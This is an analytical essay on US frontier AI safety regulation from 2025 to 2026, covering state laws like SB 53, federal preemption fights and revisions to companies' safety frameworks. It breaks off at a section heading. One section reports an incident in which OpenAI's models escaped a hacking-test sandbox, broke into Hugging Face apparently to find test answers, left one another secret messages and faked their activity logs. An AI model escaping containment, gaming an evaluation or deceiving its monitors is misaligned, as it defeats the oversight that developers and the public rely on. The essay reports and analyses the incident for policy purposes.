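In his last question at the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support "a 10-year learning period" on comprehensive state regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Su wanted an aligned federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation", and Intrator agreed with both of them. Smith liked the idea of giving the country time and thought the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", so he apparently expected some federal review.

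Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of most state laws regulating AI. The bill put no federal safety duties in their place. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to give states a financial reason to comply. State attorneys general and governors from both parties objected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay, calling it too blunt and proposing a federal transparency standard instead.

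On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years had just collapsed, and Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Still, the moratorium failed because enough senators refused to suspend state laws without a replacement, which was a defeat for the strongest form of the "not yet" argument.

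President Trump then tried to get part of the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked officials to draft a national framework for Congress to pass. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the states' laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down, though the threat of a lawsuit could still make a legislature hesitate.

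### Campaign money and the midterms

Some in the industry also tried to influence who was elected to write the laws. In August 2025 the campaign group Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supported candidates who wanted a single national framework for AI and opposed those who favoured stricter state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta funded separate groups to campaign in state elections.

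AI companies were divided over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backed candidates in favour of AI safeguards. The resulting advertisements were partly a dispute between two AI companies' allies over how much regulation those companies should face.

Leading the Future's side did badly in November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group's record in such a year also depends heavily on how many Democrats it backed, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think of preemption. They do suggest that opposing an AI safety law, even with a great deal of money,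 does not guarantee winning. Transformer thought strong federal legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 proposal, the bill would have created federal legal duties. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates still considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators of AI models to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

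The limit on blocking models closely resembles what Anthropic asked of California in 2024. It has the same weakness, because a government that has to prove imminent danger needs detailed evidence about the model, and the developer holds much of it.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A clause that overrides only the state duties a federal law replaces would give companies the single standard they say they need, but a broader clause could cancel a state's audit or reporting requirement without replacing it, and companies would again rely on their own practices in that area. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither version.

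## Writing existing safety practice into law: SB 53 and the laws that followed

The experts Governor Newsom convened after his veto reported in June 2025. They favoured an approach they called "trust but verify", in which AI companies decide how to manage their models' risks but must disclose what they do so that others can check. As a warning, they cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. Wiener based his bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

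SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own safety framework, and the state can fine a developer that does not follow its framework. This is codification, which turns a practice that companies already follow into a legal duty. A company cannot easily oppose this kind of law by appealing to its own good conduct, because it would be objecting to a duty to do what it says it already does.

### How SB 53 works

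SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

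The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

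A large frontier developer must:

1. publish a safety framework describing how it handles ten topics, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using its models inside the company;
2. follow that framework;
3. review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days;
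4. publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
5. report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
6. give staff who work on these risks an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

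The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, including reporting incidents and publishing basic facts about each model, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to each of the ten topics but does not set a level of safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that companies need only say "whether and how" they manage the risks. A developer could comply while openly setting very high danger thresholds, but it would break the law if it published a strict framework and followed a lax one.

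### What legislators took out

In early September 2025, legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside experts hired to test a company's model by attacking it. The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature. Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

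Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They argued that a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can also build a dangerous model, that a $1 million penalty was excessive for a paperwork error, that companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and that California's existing whistleblower law was sufficient. None of these objections relied on their members' good conduct. Newsom had made a similar point about small developers in his veto message, and in both cases it is a reason to widen the law.

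### "We already do this" as a reason for and against

Supporters of SB 53 argued for it by pointing to existing practice. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that all companies would compete on the same terms. In the law's findings, the legislature accepted that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all of those developers reported enough for the public to rely on.

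Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, partly because its requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It also argued against leaving those practices voluntary, because as models become more powerful, companies may have growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. As it had over SB 1047, Anthropic used its own good practice to argue for regulation, without relying on premise 2, that good practice will last.

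Anthropic had a commercial interest in this position. It was already paying for the work, so a law would cost it little and might cost a less careful rival more. That interest is a reason not to treat the endorsement as proof of virtue, but it doesn't weaken the argument about incentives. Anthropic also asked for things SB 53 did not contain, such as more detail from developers about their tests and authority for regulators to update the rules.

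OpenAI used its existing commitments to seek relief from state requirements. On 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models for national security risks.

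Part of this is reasonable. A company that has documented its safety work for the EU should not have to document it again in a different format for California. A binding law also backs the Code, so a company that relies on the Code is not just asking for trust. And Lehane was right that a state cannot match the federal government on tests that need secret information, although SB 53 does not require California to test models.

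Under this proposal, a developer could have satisfied state law by entering a voluntary federal agreement that no authority could enforce. Lehane also asked for companies to be recognized when they "sign onto" the Code, which is easier than complying with it. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the duties behind the Code until August 2026, so a signatory would have faced no active enforcement in California or the EU for the first seven months of SB 53. The public would also have lost guaranteed access to developers' safety documents, which California requires them to publish but which they send to the EU authorities privately.

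California adopted a narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, provided it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this route avoids duplicate reports, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Legislators provided no such substitute for the duty to publish and follow a framework.

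After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI and Meta offered soft support but still warned about a patchwork of state rules, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Industry lobby groups remained opposed.

### Testing the redundancy claim

Under the redundancy claim, a company already does everything the law demands. If so, it can object only to being legally required to do it, which adds record-keeping, legal fees and the risk of a fine.

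SB 53 is close to a pure test of the claim that binding rules are redundant, because each company writes most of the standard itself. If the claim is right, making a company's voluntary framework legally binding should make almost no difference.

Unlike voluntary commitments, the law reaches companies that have not acted. xAI broke a promise when it released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, and a large frontier developer that did the same in 2026 would break the law. But "level playing field" overstates the effect, because SB 53 imposes this requirement only on companies above both thresholds. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no framework on METR's list at the end of 2025, and some of them have probably never trained a large enough model to be covered.

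The law may also keep a practice going when it becomes expensive. Suppose five developers all test new models for help with biological weapons, and each has a 90% chance of continuing every year. The chance that any one developer continues for three years is 0.9³, or 73%. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five do is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%.

| Chance that a developer keeps the practice each year | One developer keeps it for three years | All five keep it for three years |
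| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 73% | 21% |
| 95% | 86% | 46% |
| 99% | 97% | 86% |

Premise 2 can therefore be true of a typical company and false of the industry. How much this matters depends on the practice. On the 90% figure, an average of 3.6 of the five developers would still be testing after three years. That rate might be tolerable for a practice like publishing model cards, because each company's card is useful by itself. It is less reassuring for testing for biological weapons risks, because a person who wants help making a weapon can use an untested model.

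Real companies are not independent. If the same pressure, such as a new competitor, tends to make all of them drop the practice together, the chance that all five keep it is higher than 21%, and could be as high as 73%. They may also copy one another's lapses, which makes a second and third lapse more likely. Copying does not change the 21% if each company's 90% assumes that its rivals are still testing, because the 21% is the chance that no company lapses, and copying can begin only after one has. Nobody has measured the true chance that a company keeps the practice for a year, and SB 53 would not raise it to 100%, because a developer can still drop a practice by rewriting its framework and publishing a justification.

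SB 53 adds least in outside checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

The whistleblower clause is the main substitute for an auditor. Under its strongest part, once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the clause protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

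"Illusion" is probably too strong a word, because SB 53 preserves other employees' right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law and makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own safety framework. An engineer who sees such a developer skip a test promised in its framework now has a violation to report, whereas before 2026 the omission might not have been illegal. The gap in protection is wider for an employee who notices a danger that the framework doesn't mention.

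For a developer with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million. Fines for several violations could add up, but they alone would not deter a company that expected to gain tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model early. A lawsuit might worry the company more, because the attorney general could demand internal documents and a court could find that it had misled the public.

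### What the legal form may cost

SB 53 mostly avoids the usual worry about binding rules, that they freeze today's methods, because a developer that finds a better test can adopt it and explain the change within 30 days. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey accepts that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, but he still supports a binding law and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point." SB 53's definitions are less flexible, since only the legislature can change the 10²⁶ threshold or the list of incidents that companies must report.

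Legal caution is a more realistic drawback. A safety team writing a voluntary document can say what it hopes to do, but when the state can fine the company for falling short, lawyers will want to review every sentence. SB 53 protects good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so a developer need not fear a fine for an honest misjudgement about a model. It does not protect a developer that fails to follow its framework. A developer therefore has reason to be most guarded in its framework, where outsiders especially want specifics.

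This could lead companies to promise less. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to delay release if a model fails a certain test, while another commits only to "consider appropriate measures". Both models fail, and both companies hold a meeting about the results and then release on schedule. Only the first company has broken the law, although its framework was better. SB 1047 would have given companies less reason to write vaguely, because having a weaker protocol than competitors would have been a legal risk.

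The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It's hard to connect this to SB 53, because competition alone could explain it, especially as the law's fines are so small. The law does at least require a large developer to explain a material change publicly, although no official can reject a bad explanation.

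### The first alleged breach

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Within weeks of the law taking effect, a company was accused of breaking it.

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul pledges, pointed out that at that level the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan,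 2026) reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and its tests suggested that this one could not.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its framework, or changed the framework before the release. Changing it would have been easy under SB 53, which requires only that a company publish the new text and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets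 is".

OpenAI may have been right about what its framework meant, but the attorney general can now ask a court to decide. When frameworks were voluntary, a company could interpret an unclear sentence in its own favour and the argument would end there. Still, OpenAI wrote the sentence, designed the tests and judged the results, and an outsider would find it hard to win a case over a word the company never defined. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

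### The intrusion that California did not have to hear about

The escape of OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 was a harder test of the law. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, inside a closed environment. The models found an unknown flaw in the only service with outside access, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it before OpenAI linked it to its own models.

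OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53, according to the state. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED took that exception to apply to OpenAI's test.

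That reading is open to doubt. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, and the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Officials would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

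Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could therefore describe what the agents did but say little about OpenAI's safety culture. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would also have required yearly audits from 2026, though an audit might not have caught a flaw that OpenAI had missed.

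Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address the risks of using its models internally, so OpenAI could have broken the law by failing to follow that part of its framework, even if it had no duty to report the hack.

OpenAI then asked California, in a post on 21 August, to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company's own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That gives OpenAI a good reason to want its rivals held to the same requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, warned that the rules could protect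 OpenAI from smaller competitors, but thought they might be necessary. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and was now using its own practice as an argument for a binding rule.

Two weeks later, five sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the companies for another voluntary agreement. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to negotiate a framework for pacing development, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. This is the lag claim, made here by legislators who had written binding rules. But they said the agreement would not replace government action, and they wanted third parties to be able to verify it, which is more than SB 53 requires of a safety framework.

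*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve colleagues, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and argues that requiring disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for later rules. It also says California still has to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it learns of serious incidents. One of the thirteen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group behind the law and now works at Anthropic, so the paper's broad approval is not disinterested. The summer's events support its criticisms, because the law missed the most informative incident of its first year.

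### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes, and the final version replaced much of the original text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

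Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It is stricter than California's law in two ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules. That office may be able to fix some problems that would require new legislation in California. However, RAISE has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

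Legislators in both California and New York accepted that culture matters. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats a finding from SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A defender of responsible culture could agree, because the finding presents good conduct as something a law needs, whereas the redundancy claim presents it as a reason to have no law. Connecticut has also passed a law covering frontier developers, SB 5, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

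CSIS compared the state bills with one another and with the EU's Code and found that the strictest had failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. This complicates the redundancy claim. Companies and their trade groups resist requirements that go beyond their current practice, and legislators often remove those requirements to get a bill passed, so the resulting law looks as if it adds little. In California, the provisions that legislators removed included independent audits, which would have added a great deal.

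Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California and New York laws in most respects, but it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), dates the first audits to 2028. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition, and both New York and California now require only that developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Since developers sell the same models in every state, Californians could learn a good deal from an Illinois audit about whether a company follows its framework. But if the auditor checks only that, the audit won't cover any commitments the company has removed from its framework by 2028.

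## How companies changed their own safety frameworks

OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026 rewrote their safety frameworks so that they could lower their own requirements if a rival was careless. These two companies had the best records on the 2023 White House pledges. Both published the new text and gave reasons, which makes the changes a useful test of premise 2, that good practice will last.

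### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could, for example, help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, and OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

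In the same update OpenAI announced an exception. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
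3. OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove this.

OpenAI's reason is that another developer's careless release makes the world more dangerous regardless of what OpenAI does, which limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. This is true to an extent, because a model's refusal to explain how to make a pathogen protects fewer people if a freely available model already explains it.

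This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies use it. Suppose five developers each carelessly release a model, and each model gives a would-be attacker an independent 10% chance of getting usable help. The first release creates a risk of 10%. The second adds 9 percentage points and the fifth adds only 6.6, because the attacker may already have succeeded with another model. The total risk after all five releases is 41%, even though each company after the first can truthfully say that it added less than the one before.

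The first condition should prevent this, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. The third requires only that OpenAI's safeguards be better than the careless rival's, so they may still be poor. The second is the most useful to outsiders, because it bars OpenAI from using the exception in secret. However, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's conduct could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without a formal adjustment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

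OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, as one of the framework's main dangers. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage). It said it would rely on other measures, such as banning political campaigns from using its products. Fortune (2025) described the change as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration, and also reported criticism of the exception for rivals.

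### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

The commitment was still in place in May 2025. It applied when Anthropic had a model that needed its stricter "ASL-3" security against theft but that security was not ready. If a new model in training became as capable as that one, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

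Even then, a footnote allowed for an exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote predates the very similar exception that OpenAI added in April 2025.

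On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The most demanding requirements, under which a developer must argue convincingly that its models will not cause a catastrophe, are now recommendations. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

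| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause training if the required security is missing | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every close rival can show strong safety | Pause training if the required security is missing | Delay until it at least matches them |
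| A close rival is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic decides that the rival's conduct justifies lower safeguards | No promise to delay |

A company loses little by waiting when it is far ahead or when its rivals are equally careful. It would lose the most by waiting when a careless rival is close behind, and Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that situation. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

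Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others kept developing AI without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the old text and used the footnote if that situation arose. Changing a promise openly in advance is more honest than breaking it under pressure, but it also means the prospect of competition was enough to end the commitment.

### Anthropic's reasons

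In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its tests had become hard to interpret. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Even an extensive laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models appear before they end.
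- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which calls the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The last reason is the most practical, but it is an odd argument against a promise to pause, because the promise was meant for the case where safeguards were not ready. If safeguards are impossible, the old policy implied a long pause, which Anthropic was no longer willing to promise.

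The political reason is more relevant to the appeal to responsible culture. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, governments would be ready to require safeguards of everyone. It had counted on its own commitments leading to collective action, and it scaled them back when the federal government did not act. At least for the most expensive practices, good practice depends on the law, so an executive is wrong to say that it makes a law unnecessary.

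The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and get an outside review if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. It needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in its governance, to rely heavily on the argument that rivals make its own contribution to risk small. It also promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust power to approve its choice of outside reviewers.

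That month Anthropic also clarified that "we remain free" to pause development whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to do that, but the old policy mattered because it said in advance when Anthropic would have to pause.

Some earlier revisions were smaller. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. Until May 2025, its ASL-3 security standard had to stop all model thieves except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, arguing that attackers were more likely to get round a model's safeguards as users than to steal the model. It also put the standard into effect for the first time that month.

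Both explanations are reasonable, and a company with a poor safety culture is unlikely to have volunteered that it was three days late. But in both cases Anthropic relaxed a requirement on itself, and no outsider could reject the change. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. However, Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the law's requirements in a separate document, so the law may not have required it to justify the February rewrite.

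### What the defence concedes

Anthropic mainly argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe. It says developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and a more careful developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

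This works only if rivals would keep going when Anthropic stops, and if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes them safer than they would otherwise be. The first condition is likely, and there is some evidence for the second, since Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. But if rivals copied the original promise, they may also copy its removal. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz raises the critics' question of why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen them.

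If the defence is entirely right, it excuses Anthropic, because no single company could have kept the promise without letting a worse company take the lead. But it also implies that even a company with sincere values cannot be expected to keep a safety practice that puts it at a disadvantage while its rivals do not. This nearly contradicts premise 2. An executive who uses competition to excuse a weaker framework cannot consistently assure legislators that responsible companies will stay responsible without a law.

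Anthropic accepts this implication, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulatory input.

OpenAI's positions are harder to reconcile. Three weeks after the company published its exception for careless rivals, Sam Altman told senators that industry should work out standards before a government body adopted them. But the exception lets OpenAI lower its own standard when another company behaves badly, which is a good reason to want a standard that does not depend on rivals' conduct.

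The concession covers pausing, which could make a company lose its lead, but not every safety practice. Anthropic says it adopted its ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost, and it has promised to keep them. A defender of responsible culture could therefore argue that companies will keep up the less burdensome practices by themselves and that only the more burdensome ones need a law. This position is respectable, but it concedes the need for a law when a model is most dangerous and stopping is most valuable.

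Companies might also solve the problem without a law by making their promises conditional on one another. If every developer agreed to delay whenever the others did, none would fall behind the others. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals partly does this, but it applies only if there is "strong evidence" that all the competitors close to building a highly capable model are being careful. One secretive or reckless company therefore releases Anthropic from the promise. Outside inspectors could deal with secrecy, but they could not restrain a company that refused to take part.

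Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, makes a different objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is not sure whether it is right for a company to build a technology that threatens everyone because it would do so more safely than its competitors. But he argues that a company that takes this on must do everything in its power to "change the circumstances". By that standard, Anthropic's requests to legislators matter as much as its own policy.

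### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself.

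*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

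The charge about pausing is accurate, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which the company announced and explained the same day. The lobbying charge is partly right. Anthropic got SB 1047 softened, but it then leaned towards supporting the bill and later endorsed SB 53. Igor Babuschkin, a signatory, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, was a safety adviser to xAI in 2024. These ties do not make the charges false, but the statement criticizes only Anthropic and does not show that its rivals are safer.

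Anthropic had set out its position before the statement appeared, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September following a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic's safeguards could be among the strongest in the industry and still be inadequate, and since February the policy has required a delay only in the two situations above.

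Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a better answer in October. Defending the company's record, he said it had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety and had turned away companies under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Both decisions presumably cost Anthropic sales, so they are stronger evidence of its values than a policy document, although the account of its motives comes from the company itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a fair middle position, calling Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong" but probably still inadequate.

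### How companies behaved under pressure

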